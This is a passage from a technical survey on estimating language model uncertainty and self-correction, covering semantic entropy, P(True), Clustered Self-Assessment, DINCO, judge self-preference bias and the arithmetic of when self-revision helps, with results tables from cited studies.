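Tomov and colleagues estimated the true answer probabilities for 468 questions from MAQA, a set of questions with several right answers, and 2,553 from AmbigQA. They counted how often each answer appears together with the question's keywords in English Wikipedia. These counts only roughly approximate how often a good model should give each answer, although counts from another large collection of text were similar. They measured how often, of two questions, the one with the higher uncertainty score also had higher epistemic uncertainty. This measure is interpreted like AUROC. Across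 six models, semantic entropy scored 0.73–0.91 on TriviaQA but only 0.52–0.59 on MAQA and 0.57–0.67 on AmbigQA. On the most ambiguous questions, many of the uncertainty scores tended to be higher when epistemic uncertainty was lower.

The problem doesn't depend on this definition of epistemic uncertainty. Staliūnaitė and colleagues used the ordinary test, which counts an answer as correct if it matches any valid answer, and also found that semantic entropy tracked errors well on unambiguous questions but only weakly on ambiguous ones. They report that about 16% of TriviaQA questions are ambiguous, so the problem affects even a standard benchmark for these methods.

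Knowing which questions are ambiguous would help predict errors. Training separate error predictors for ambiguous and unambiguous questions, as Staliūnaitė and colleagues did, raised the prediction-rejection ratio of some uncertainty measures by more than 0.10. But ambiguity is hard to detect. With Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.54 for telling ambiguous AmbigQA questions from unambiguous ones. A classifier that used the model's hidden states reached 0.73 on AmbigQA but only 0.56 on TriviaQA.

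Yang and colleagues, who created MAQA, found, however, that entropy and consistency remained useful when questions had several right answers. Tomov and colleagues note that the model had to list all the answers at once in that experiment. A model that knows the full list can repeat it in every sample, so disagreement again suggests missing knowledge. Users who expect several right answers can therefore ask for all of them. For example, if they ask for all the prime numbers below 20 instead of just one, they avoid mistaking a variety of correct answers for uncertainty.

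### Whether post-training weakens the signal

After a model has learned from large amounts of text, developers usually train it further to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. This post-training can concentrate the model's probability on fewer answers. If it does this for wrong answers as well as right ones, agreement among the model's answers becomes weaker evidence that an answer is right.

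Tomov and colleagues tested three models before and after post-training. The table gives the TriviaQA ranking scores for semantic entropy and for a small neural network that predicts epistemic uncertainty from a model's hidden states.

| Model | Semantic entropy, before | After | Hidden states, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
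| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

After post-training, semantic entropy became much less informative for Gemma and Qwen but slightly more informative for Llama, so the effect probably depends on how the developer post-trains the model. The hidden states became more informative for all three. This suggests that post-training can make the samples agree even when the hidden states still contain signs of uncertainty, which a user who sees only text can't access.

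Simhi and colleagues found that post-training also made models more certain of their mistakes. With the child's introduction, about 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9. This is bad for calibration, but it needn't harm the ranking if the probabilities of right answers also rise.

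Post-training doesn't destroy the signal entirely. Farquhar and colleagues' average AUROC of 0.790 came only from chat or instruction-tuned models. Some of the narrowing may be reversible. If post-training acted only like a lower temperature, sampling at a higher temperature would undo it. Seifi and colleagues found that raising the temperature from 0.1 to 1 increased the AUROC of the highest token entropy on short answers from 0.62 to 0.75. But if post-training has made a wrong answer almost certain, a moderate increase in temperature won't bring back the right one.

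Long reasoning could raise or lower the share of errors that are consistent across samples. A longer chain has more places where two samples can diverge, which could expose a lucky guess. It also gives the model a chance to correct slips, and the errors that remain may be the systematic ones. Del and colleagues' results show that disagreement between chains is still informative for reasoning models, but not what share of the remaining errors is consistent. Tan and colleagues' counts can't settle this either, because none of their nine models was a reasoning model.

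### Rewording, second models and token probabilities

Ordinary sampling tests only whether an answer changes with the random seed. Rewording the question tests whether it also changes with differences in wording that shouldn't matter. Simhi and colleagues' results suggest that this could expose many errors. Of the questions that a model got wrong with at least one of the two introductions, it got only 30–50% wrong with both, so comparing the two answers would have revealed a conflict in at least half of the cases.

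That estimate is probably too optimistic for ordinary questions, because Simhi and colleagues included only questions that the model could answer correctly without an introduction. A misconception learned from the training data is likely to survive any rewording. Confident errors were also more stable than other errors. When confidence was measured by first-token probability, the confident errors under the two introductions had an overlap of 18–36%, compared with 3–13% for random sets of errors of the same size.

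Seifi and colleagues tested this more directly, using models that answer questions about images. One method they tested, VL-Uncertainty, makes progressively larger changes to the image and the question, then clusters the answers. With ten samples, its average AUROC was 0.71, the same as that of plain semantic entropy. Because the method changes both the image and the text, this result doesn't isolate the effect of rewording, but it gives no reason to expect a large gain.

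Comparing different models looks more promising. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made consistent errors. This result covers one pair of models from different developers, and models with more similar training data may share more mistakes.

One way to use several models is to compute the *mutual information* between the answer and the choice of model. This is the entropy of the pooled answers minus the average entropy within each model:

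$$\mathrm{MI} = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

Here $p_m$ is the answer distribution of model $m$, and $\bar{p}$ is the average over all $M$ models. Suppose two models each give the same answer in every sample. If their answers differ, each model has an entropy of zero and the pooled answers have an entropy of 0.69 nats, so the mutual information is 0.69 nats. If both models give the same wrong answer, the mutual information is zero.

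Tomov and colleagues combined Llama, Gemma and Qwen in this way. On TriviaQA, the post-trained versions scored 0.87, better than semantic entropy for any of the three alone. On the ambiguous questions, both the base and post-trained versions scored only 0.50–0.60. Disagreement between two models looks the same whether both answers are right or one is wrong, so a second model helps with consistent errors but not with ambiguity.

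Sampling from several models multiplies the compute required. Tan and colleagues instead run a second model just once, on the question and the first model's answer. A probe uses the second model's hidden states to estimate whether the answer is wrong, and a weighted average combines this estimate with one from a probe on the first model. Adding the second model raised the average AUROC on consistent errors from 0.75 to 0.83, as the earlier table shows.

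A larger second model helps more, perhaps simply because it is a better model. For Qwen2.5-7B's answers to SciQ questions, the probe on its own hidden states had an AUROC of 0.825. Adding Llama 3.2 3B raised this to 0.845, and adding Llama 3.1 70B raised it to 0.879. When the second model was Qwen2.5-72B, the best weighting ignored the 7B model's hidden states. The method then amounts to having a better model check the answer, and it may be simpler to ask that model the question directly. The gain from the 3B model is smaller but more interesting, because that model is weaker than the one it checks. All these probes need labelled answers for training and access to the models' hidden states.

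Adding token probabilities takes less computation, but it helps less with consistent errors. CoCoA, a method by Vashurin and colleagues (2025), multiplies a score based on the greedy answer's token probabilities by that answer's average dissimilarity to the samples. If the samples all mean the same as the greedy answer, the dissimilarity and the product are both close to zero, whatever the token probabilities are. Multiplication can therefore refine the ranking of questions on which the samples disagree, but it can't detect errors that all the samples share.

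Semantic Energy, by Ma and colleagues (2025), targets unanimous errors. It replaces the cluster probabilities with a score computed from the raw token scores before softmax. Softmax keeps only the differences between raw scores, so a token can have a probability near 1 whether its raw score is high or low. The method uses the discarded level of the raw scores as a further sign of confidence. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues use leftover probability for a similar purpose, and it separated a wrong unanimous answer from a right one in the Sergeant Cuff and albedo examples. But Tan and colleagues' average AUROC of 0.56 for token probabilities on consistent errors suggests that such cases are hard to separate reliably. When a model repeats a mistake in every sample, it usually also gives that mistake a high probability.

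## Letting the model judge an answer beside its alternatives

Agreement and token probabilities both come from generating answers. A user can also show the model a finished answer and ask whether it is right. The model may be better at judging an answer than at producing one, much as a person who can't recall an author's name may still recognize it in a list. Judging may also catch some errors that all the samples share. In Tan and colleagues' tests, P(True) detected these consistent errors only weakly, but better than semantic entropy did.

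However, the model's verdict is itself an output that depends on the prompt. Much of the research on this approach concerns which alternatives to show beside the answer and how to correct for their effect on the verdict.

### P(True) and brainstormed alternatives

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, proposed P(True) as a confidence score. The model first answers the question. A second prompt then contains the question, the proposed answer and two options, true and false. The score is the model's probability for the "true" option, which later studies usually rescale so that the two options add up to one:

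$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{p(\text{A})}{p(\text{A}) + p(\text{B})}$$

An extended version also lists other samples. For the question about Australia's capital, the prompt might look like this:

```
Question: What is the capital of Australia?
Some ideas: Canberra / Sydney / Canberra / Melbourne / Canberra
Proposed answer: Sydney
Is this answer true or false?
(A) True
(B) False
Choice: (
```

The model doesn't need to write an explanation. One step of generation gives the probabilities of "A" and "B".

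Kadavath and colleagues tested models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters on trivia, arithmetic, predicting the last words of passages, GSM8K and short programming problems. When the prompt contained a single answer and no worked examples, P(True) was usually close to 50% and poorly calibrated. Adding up to 20 worked examples with the correct verdicts improved calibration more than AUROC. Showing the model five samples instead of one clearly helped on tasks with short answers, but helped less on GSM8K and programming, where answers are long. For the largest model, answers with a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers overall.

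Models of every size were better at classifying smaller models' answers than their own answers. This makes sense, because a model's own mistakes are by definition answers that it gave a reasonable probability.

Showing the alternatives helps, perhaps because they remind the model of a better answer, so that "Sydney" looks less convincing next to "Canberra". But the list also shows how often each answer came up. Canberra appears three times out of five in the prompt above, so a model could reach the right verdict just by counting. Kadavath and colleagues compared this prompt with one that had no alternatives, not with the vote share, so their result doesn't show that reading the samples works better than counting them.

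### Turning the clusters into options

Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Clustered Self-Assessment*, remove the repeats, which also removes the vote counts. Their method has four steps:

1. Take the greedy answer as the one to score, and draw a few more samples at a temperature of 0.5.
2. Cluster all the answers with DeBERTa. The rule is looser than mutual entailment, since two answers can share a cluster as long as neither contradicts the other.
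3. Write a multiple-choice question with one option for each cluster, plus "None of the above".
4. Give this question to the same model, and use its probability for the letter of the greedy answer as the confidence score.

In the Australian example, the options would be Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne and "None of the above". If the model gives the first option a probability of 0.85, its confidence in Canberra is 0.85, whether seven or only four of the ten samples named it.

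Cao and colleagues tested seven open models on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, with eight extra samples per question. They also tested the method without clustering, so that every sample became its own option, and without alternatives, which reduced it to P(True) for a single answer. The table gives AUROCs for three of the models.

| Model and questions | Full method | Without clustering | Without alternatives |
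|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, TriviaQA | 0.940 | 0.874 | 0.890 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, Natural Questions | 0.850 | 0.741 | 0.785 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 0.927 | 0.903 | 0.832 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 0.846 | 0.778 | 0.729 |
| Gemma 3 12B, TriviaQA | 0.930 | 0.914 | 0.737 |
| Gemma 3 12B, Natural Questions | 0.843 | 0.787 | 0.609 |

Showing Qwen2.5-32B unclustered alternatives gave worse results than showing it none. The same was true of two other models on Natural Questions, but even unclustered alternatives helped the remaining models. The harm probably occurs because equivalent options split the model's probability. Suppose six of nine options are different wordings of "Canberra", and the model gives them a total probability of 0.9. If it divides this evenly, each of the six, including the greedy answer, gets only 0.15. Confidence therefore falls most for the answers that appear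 most often among the samples.

The scores were also better calibrated. For Qwen2.5-32B on TriviaQA, their Brier score was 0.084, compared with 0.117 for P(True) and 0.120 for semantic entropy rescaled to between 0 and 1. The method also worked on one-sentence summaries of news articles. With the same model, its AUROC was 0.797, compared with 0.709 for P(True), the next best score.

Some of the gain over P(True) may come from the change in format, since choosing between an answer and "None of the above" is not quite the same task as choosing between true and false. When all the samples agree on a wrong answer, "None of the above" is the only alternative left, which may also be a weakness. Kadavath and colleagues found that replacing one option of an exam question with "none of the above" made their models less accurate and less well calibrated. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose it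 too rarely, and worked examples didn't fix this. If newer models have the same bias, their confidence in consistent errors will be too high.

The method needs token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide. Post-training may also distort these probabilities. Cao and colleagues used the base versions of Qwen3 and Gemma 3, so their calibration results may not hold for the chat versions that most people use. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained on human feedback gave much too extreme probabilities for multiple-choice options. Raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected this on three tests, so a small set of labelled questions may be enough to fix the problem.

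Cao and colleagues also trained a probe to predict their score from the model's hidden states for a single answer, as Kossen and colleagues had done for semantic entropy. After training on TriviaQA, this probe had a clearly better Brier score on Natural Questions than either a semantic entropy probe or a probe trained on correctness labels.

### Suggestibility and competing claims

Another problem with asking about only one answer is that a model that knows little about the subject may give a claim more credit simply because it is in the prompt. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, call this *suggestibility*. In their example, a model that doesn't know when the actor Kang Ji-hwan was born might give 60% confidence to the claim that he was born in 1980. Asked separately about 1990, it might give 60% again, although at most one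 can be right.

Their method, DINCO (distractor-normalized coherence), uses this inconsistency to correct the confidence. Let $v(c)$ be the confidence the model reports in claim $c$, and $u(c)$ the confidence it would report without the effect of suggestion. Wang and Stengel-Eskin assume that suggestion multiplies the confidence in all competing claims by about the same factor $\beta$:

$$v(c) = \beta\, u(c)$$

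If the claims exclude each other and cover every possibility, the undistorted confidences add up to one. The total of the reported confidences is then an estimate of the factor:

$$\sum_c v(c) = \beta \sum_c u(c) = \beta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad u(c) = \frac{v(c)}{\sum_{c'} v(c')}$$

The model's confidences in the two birth years add up to 1.2, so the corrected confidence in each is $0.6/1.2 = 0.5$. If the model also gives 60% to 1985, the total is 1.8 and the confidence in each year falls to 0.33. If it instead gives 95% to one year and 2% to each of two others, the total is 0.99 and the confidence in the first year only changes from 0.95 to about 0.96.

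A practical version needs a few safeguards, because the list of alternatives is never perfect:

$$\hat{u}(c_0) = \frac{v(c_0)}{\max\left(1,\; v(c_0) + \sum_{c} w(c)\, v(c)\right)}$$

Here $c_0$ is the answer to score, and the sum runs over the alternatives, which Wang and Stengel-Eskin call distractors. The maximum prevents the correction from raising the confidence. Without it, if the model gave 30% to one year and 10% to another, dividing by their sum of 0.4 would raise the 30% to 75%, even though the right year may be missing from the list.

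The weight $w(c)$ comes from an entailment model and has two factors. One reduces the weight of alternatives that repeat each other, so "1990" and "the year 1990" together count about as much as one claim. The other reduces the weight of alternatives that don't contradict the answer, such as "the 1980s" when the answer is 1980. With Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, the correction lowered the expected calibration error of P(True) from 0.240 to 0.171 with these weights, but raised it to 0.358 without them. So duplicates hurt calibration here too, even though the model judges each claim in a separate prompt.

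Beam search supplies the alternatives for short answers. For claims in a longer text, the model writes similar but false claims, such as one that gives a different birthplace.

DINCO's final score is the average of the corrected confidence and the answer's vote share among the samples. If three of five samples give 1980, the score in the first example is $(0.5 + 0.6)/2 = 0.55$.

Averaging the two numbers makes sense only if they carry different information, and they seem to. Wang and Stengel-Eskin had Qwen3-8B produce ten answers to each of 1,000 TriviaQA questions, then asked it separately whether each answer was correct. The answer with the highest generation probability also had the highest P(True) on only 592 questions. This doesn't show which of the two answers was right more often on the other 408.

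### What DINCO gains

Wang and Stengel-Eskin allowed about ten calls per question for each method that uses repeated calls. The vote share used ten samples, and DINCO used five samples and five alternatives. SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard for leading models.

| Model and questions | P(True): ECE, AUROC | Vote share: ECE, AUROC | DINCO: ECE, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
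| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.240, 0.817 | 0.236, 0.785 | 0.097, 0.879 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, TriviaQA | 0.387, 0.720 | 0.233, 0.780 | 0.177, 0.835 |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 0.547, 0.644 | 0.220, 0.750 | 0.089, 0.786 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, SimpleQA | 0.409, 0.617 | 0.170, 0.748 | 0.088, 0.762 |

DINCO beat the vote share on both measures in all four cases, so the model's judgement added information beyond the sample counts. The gains were larger and more consistent in calibration than in ranking. With GPT-4.1, the plain probability of the answer had a slightly higher AUROC (0.800) than DINCO, although it was badly calibrated. For the smallest model, averaging the corrected confidence with the vote share gave worse calibration than using the corrected confidence alone, which had an ECE of 0.084.

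With Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, the vote share was still less well calibrated at 100 samples than DINCO was at ten calls, even though the 100 samples took 7.6 times as much compute. At ten calls each, DINCO takes 32% more compute than the vote share, because the model has to judge each alternative as well as generate it. A version that does both in one step reduces the extra compute to about 10%.

Part of the improvement comes from reducing *confidence saturation*, the clustering of a model's confidence scores at a few values near 100%. If hundreds of answers share the same top score, no threshold can separate the right ones from the wrong ones. For P(True) with Qwen3-8B, any threshold that accepted a useful share of the right answers also accepted at least about 24% of the wrong ones. Wang and Stengel-Eskin measured saturation by the share of question pairs with different scores, where a higher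 share means less saturation. The share was 67% for P(True), 83% for the vote share with 100 samples and 99.8% for DINCO.

DINCO does much worse without token probabilities. In the text-only version, the model lists the alternatives and states a percentage for each in a separate prompt. With GPT-4.1, this gave an AUROC of 0.605, well below the vote share's 0.750, although calibration was somewhat better. A user who can see only text and wants to know which answers to doubt is probably better off counting votes.

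The method also depends on the model being uncertain when it is wrong. Wang and Stengel-Eskin found that the total confidence over ten competing answers tended to be higher when the model's answer was wrong. But a model with a firm misconception may give 95% confidence to the wrong answer and almost none to the others. The total is then close to one, so the correction barely changes the 95%.

Cao and colleagues put all the alternatives in one prompt, while Wang and Stengel-Eskin deliberately put them in separate prompts. A model that states percentages for several answers at once can make them add up to 100%, which hides the inconsistency that DINCO relies on. Asking Qwen3-8B for ten guesses with percentages in one reply gave an AUROC of only 0.604. But Cao and colleagues used token probabilities instead of stated percentages, and their results show that a shared prompt can work well. The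 two studies used different models and ways of grading answers, so their AUROCs don't show which design is better.

### Testing whether an answer shifts

A model's suggestibility can also help to estimate its uncertainty. *Iterative prompting*, which Yadkori and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds an answer to the prompt, repeats the question and checks whether the model's next answer shifts towards the one in the prompt. A large shift suggests that the model has little information about the subject and is relying on the prompt instead.

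Showing a model a possible answer could help with questions that have several right answers. Suppose two models each answer "Elsa" half the time and "Anna" half the time when asked to name a princess in *Frozen*. Their semantic entropy is the same, 0.69 nats. If the prompt suggests one of these names as a possible answer, the first model still splits evenly, but the second gives the suggested name 90% of the time. The mutual information between the suggested answer and the model's next answer measures this dependence. The calculation is the same as for several models, with the suggestions in place of the models. The mutual information is zero for the first model. For the second, each suggestion leaves an entropy of 0.33 nats, so the mutual information is $0.69 - 0.33 \approx 0.37$ nats. Tomov and colleagues proved that a single answer distribution can't separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty,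 but that limit doesn't apply to this test because it compares distributions under different prompts.

*Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar test for single tokens. The test starts with an unfinished text, such as "Vänern is the largest lake in", and takes several candidates for the next token from a small model. For each candidate, it builds a prompt containing the text, the candidate and then the text again. If the model lacks knowledge, it should tend to repeat the candidate, so the entropy of its next prediction should be low for at least one of these prompts.

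Since the true uncertainty was unknown, Ahdritz and colleagues used a much larger model as a reference. If LLaMA 65B was confident where LLaMA 7B was not, they counted the smaller model's uncertainty as a lack of knowledge. The repetition test did better than chance without training. Simple probes on the small model's hidden states had AUROCs above 0.9, but training them required labels from the large model.

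Jawad and Caragea (2026), in *CaliDist*, apply the idea to classification, where the possible answers are known in advance. They add misleading hints to the prompt, such as a statement that Wikipedia gives a different label, and record two things:

- $\mu$, the share of hints that change the model's answer, with each change weighted by the confidence in the new answer
- $\delta$, the gap between the original confidence and the average confidence after the hints

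The reliability score is $(1-\mu)/\delta$. Suppose a model's original confidence is 0.9 and it sees two hints. It changes its answer after the first, with confidence 0.8, and keeps it after the second, with confidence 0.7. Then $\mu$ is 0.4, $\delta$ is 0.15 and the score is 4. If it had kept its answer both times with an average confidence of 0.85, the score would be 20. A function fitted on a small labelled set converts the score into a factor between 0 and 1, which multiplies the original confidence.

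Across seven benchmarks and six models, this lowered the average ECE from 23% to 7%. Answers that rarely changed were much more likely to be right. The factor can only lower the confidence, so the method suits overconfident models, as most of these apparently were. As with DINCO, the method will not detect a misconception that the model holds firmly.

### Preference for one's own text

A model judging its own answers may also favour them because it wrote them. This *self-preference* is hard to measure because a good model may prefer its own answer simply because it is better. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) deals with this by comparing how different judges rank the same medical answer. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did. Telling the judges which model had written each answer reduced the bias by only about 8%, so hiding the names does little to prevent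 it.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that earlier studies exaggerated the problem. A model is often a bad judge of the questions it answers badly, so it may pick its own answer more or less at random. They therefore replaced the judge's own bad answer with a similarly bad one from another model, and measured how much more often the judge chose its own answer than the replacement.

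The correction makes a large difference to Qwen2.5's results on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests. The table covers only cases where a panel of other models preferred the rival answer.

| Judge | Average probability of choosing its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.4% | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.6% | 4.9 |
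| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.9% | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3% | 11.9 |

The smallest model looks the most biased by the raw measure, but its choices were nearly random. The larger models made fewer bad choices, but more of those seem to come from genuine self-preference. This pattern comes from one model family and one set of requests. Across all of Roytburg and colleagues' experiments, about half of the earlier findings lost statistical significance.

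Familiar wording doesn't fully explain the remaining bias. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared how judges treated their own and other models' outputs among the texts most predictable to each judge. The ratio, where 1 means equal treatment, was 1.48 for programming problems but only 1.03 for health questions. The programming ratio rose to 1.88 for outputs that the judge recognized as its own. Self-preference also grew with output length on both benchmarks, perhaps because long answers are harder to check.

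These studies compare a model's answers with those of other models. In P(True), Clustered Self-Assessment and DINCO, all the alternatives come from the model itself, so authorship alone gives no reason to prefer one over another. Self-preference could still raise the model's confidence in all of them. That would harm the calibration of P(True), but should harm DINCO less, because DINCO divides out anything that raises confidence in all the competing claims by the same factor. Self-preference could also harm the ranking if it is stronger for some answers than for others, as the effect of length suggests.

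### The order of the options

Multiple-choice questions can add another bias, since a model may favour a letter or a position. Clustered Self-Assessment always lists the greedy answer as option A, so a preference for the first option would raise every score. Cao and colleagues checked for this by reversing and shuffling the options. On TriviaQA, AUROC changed by at most 0.006 for any of the seven models. On Natural Questions, the changes were small for the Qwen models, but reversing the order lowered AUROC from 0.843 to 0.822 for Gemma 3 12B and from 0.821 to 0.797 for Gemma 3 27B.

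Since AUROC ignores calibration, the model could still be assigning too much confidence to the first option. A cautious user could ask the question with the options in several orders and average the results for each answer. Each extra run needs only one output token, so this takes much less compute than drawing more samples.

### Why semantic entropy won the early tests

In the 2024 comparison, semantic entropy clearly beat P(True), even though P(True) had the samples in its prompt. Cao and colleagues report that P(True) beat semantic entropy in some cases, and their own method beats both. The table gives AUROCs for Qwen2.5-32B with different numbers of extra samples. P(True)'s AUROC stays the same throughout the table because it judges the answer without the extra samples.

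| Questions | Extra samples | P(True) | Semantic entropy | Clustered Self-Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2 | 0.890 | 0.757 | 0.933 |
| TriviaQA | 8 | 0.890 | 0.844 | 0.940 |
| TriviaQA | 16 | 0.890 | 0.871 | 0.941 |
| Natural Questions | 2 | 0.785 | 0.735 | 0.840 |
| Natural Questions | 8 | 0.785 | 0.799 | 0.850 |
| Natural Questions | 16 | 0.785 | 0.812 | 0.851 |

Whether P(True) or semantic entropy performs better depends on the questions, the number of samples and the model. With eight samples on TriviaQA, P(True) did better for four of the seven models, but semantic entropy led by 0.11 for Gemma 3 12B. On Natural Questions, semantic entropy did better for all seven.

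Better models probably explain part of the change since 2024. Farquhar and colleagues had already seen P(True) improve with model size, as had Kadavath and colleagues. A model needs some relevant knowledge to judge an answer, whereas semantic entropy can detect uncertainty from disagreement among the samples alone.

The prompt matters too. Farquhar and colleagues listed all ten samples without clustering them, and had to leave out some of the worked examples when the prompt became too long. Cao and colleagues' results don't prove that the repeats did harm, because repeated answers can't split the probability in a true-or-false question as they do among multiple-choice options. But ten full sentences, many of them equivalent, are a less direct comparison than one option for each meaning. Kadavath and colleagues had also found that alternatives helped less when answers were long.

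The newer comparison may in turn put semantic entropy at a disadvantage. Cao and colleagues clustered the answers with DeBERTa, whereas the 2024 study used GPT-3.5. They also sampled at a temperature of 0.5 instead of 1, so the samples disagreed less often. Their own method depends less on disagreement, because the model needs only one plausible alternative to compare the answer with. This may be why their method with two extra samples beat semantic entropy with sixteen.

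## Critiquing and revising a single answer

A confidence score shows which answers to doubt, but it doesn't supply better ones. One way to try to improve an answer is to ask the model to find and fix its mistakes. Researchers call this *intrinsic self-correction* when the model works without tools, correct labels or other outside feedback. However, the model may also change a correct answer to a wrong one.

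### Answer, critique, revision

*Self-Refine*, by Madaan and colleagues (2023), is an early form of the method. One model does all the work:

1. The model answers the question.
2. A second prompt contains the question and the answer, and the model writes an assessment of the answer, known as a *self-critique*.
3. A third prompt adds the critique and asks for a revised answer.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the critique finds no more faults or the loop reaches a fixed number of rounds.

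For the earlier question about the average speed of a round trip at 30 km/h out and 60 km/h back, a model might first answer 45 km/h. A good critique would point out that the slower leg takes twice as long, and the revision would give 40 km/h. A bad critique would confirm that 30 and 60 average to 45.

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods that use written feedback, reports substantial gains from Self-Refine on a range of generation tasks. But Huang and colleagues (2023) found that models often failed to improve their answers on reasoning tasks without outside feedback. Kamoi and colleagues (2024) reviewed the literature and argued that many reported successes came from unrealistic set-ups or unfair comparisons.

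Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) give examples of both problems in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. Some early systems used the correct answers during revision, and Self-Refine used weak prompts for the first answers, which exaggerated how much revision could improve them. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues concluded that no major work had yet shown successful intrinsic self-correction through prompting alone.

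Correct labels make a large difference because the loop can use them to stop once an answer is right. Suppose a model gets 60% of a set of four-option questions right, and the loop revises only the wrong answers. Picking at random among the options not yet tried would raise accuracy to 73% after one retry, 87% after two and 100% after three, without any critique. In real use nobody knows which answers are wrong, so the loop may also change right answers to wrong ones.

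Self-critique can also appear to improve answers because it uses more model calls or a more careful prompt than the baseline. One round of the loop above takes three calls, so a fair test would compare it with a majority vote over three sampled answers and with a single answer to an equally careful prompt.

### When revision breaks even

Let $a$ be the accuracy of the first answers. The repair rate $f$ is the share of wrong answers that become right after revision, and the damage rate $b$ is the share of right answers that become wrong. Revision repairs $(1-a)f$ of all the questions and damages $ab$ of them, so the new accuracy is

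$$a' = a + (1-a)f - ab$$

It is higher than $a$ only if $(1-a)f > ab$, which is the same as

$$\frac{f}{b} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

The right-hand side is the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. A more accurate model has more right answers that it could make wrong by revising, and fewer wrong answers that it could correct.

| Initial accuracy | Break-even $f/b$ | Highest tolerable damage rate if $f = 0.2$ |
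|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.43 | 47% |
| 50% | 1 | 20% |
| 80% | 4 | 5% |
| 90% | 9 | 2.2% |
| 95% | 19 | 1.1% |

A model that ignored its first answer and drew a new sample would, on average, correct as many answers as it spoiled. If it gets a question right with probability $p$, it goes from wrong to right with probability $(1-p)p$ and from right to wrong with the same probability, $p(1-p)$. Corrections are therefore evidence that a critique works only if they outnumber the spoiled answers.

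If both rates stay constant, another round applies the same formula to the new accuracy:

$$a_{n+1} = f + (1-f-b)\,a_n$$

Setting $a_{n+1} = a_n$ gives the accuracy at which further rounds change nothing on average:

$$a^* = \frac{f}{f+b}, \qquad a_n = a^* + (1-f-b)^n\,(a_0 - a^*)$$

The second formula shows that accuracy converges to $a^*$ from any starting point, unless both rates are 0 or both are 1. With a repair rate of 0.2 and a damage rate of 0.05, the limit is 80%. A model that starts at 60% rises to 65% after one round and 69% after two, while one that starts at 90% falls to 87.5% after one round and keeps falling towards 80%.

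In practice the rates probably change, because the first round fixes the easiest errors. Suppose that 50 of 100 wrong answers are slips, which each round repairs with a probability of 0.6, and the other 50 are misconceptions that it never repairs. The first round repairs 30 answers, a rate of 0.30. That leaves 20 slips among 70 errors, so the second round repairs 12 and the rate falls to 0.17. The model can fix at most half of the errors, although the constant-rate formula predicts that, without damage, it will eventually fix them all. Damage may also decline, because right answers that survive one round tend to be more secure. But repeated requests to look for errors could make the model more likely to report one that isn't there.

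In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Self-Refine with Qwen2.5-3B. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose slightly, from 71.4% after one round of revision to 72.7% after two.

### Where revision helped in 2026

The most informative recent test of prompting alone comes from Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* They tested five models on six benchmarks at a temperature of 0, so their results don't depend on lucky samples. Three of the benchmarks were word games. The others were:

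- Boolean satisfiability (SAT), in which the model must make every clause of a logical formula true by setting each variable to true or false
- BBEH, or BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks
- HLE, or Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions

The models checked and revised their answers in response to a single prompt for SAT and the word games, but critiqued them in a separate step for BBEH and HLE. Average accuracy across the five models rose by 17.5 percentage points on SAT but only 1.8 on the multiple-choice part of BBEH.

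Stav and colleagues report repaired and damaged answers as shares of all questions. The table converts them into the rates in the formula.

| Model and benchmark | Before | After | $f$ | $b$ | $f/b$ | Break-even $f/b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, SAT | 34.6% | 65.0% | 0.50 | 0.06 | 8.0 | 0.53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0% | 34.5% | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
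| Gemini 3 Pro, BBEH multiple choice | 84.0% | 85.1% | 0.25 | 0.03 | 7.2 | 5.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, HLE multiple choice | 13.5% | 20.0% | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.16 |

Mistral Large on SAT and Claude Haiku 4.5 on BBEH started with almost the same accuracy. Mistral Large corrected 76 of its 153 wrong answers and changed only 5 of its 81 right answers to wrong ones. If these rates held, its accuracy would approach 89% with further rounds. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 51 answers (12.75% of all questions) and changed 53 right answers to wrong ones (13.25%). Answering every question afresh would produce about the same result, so there is no sign that the critiques helped the model distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

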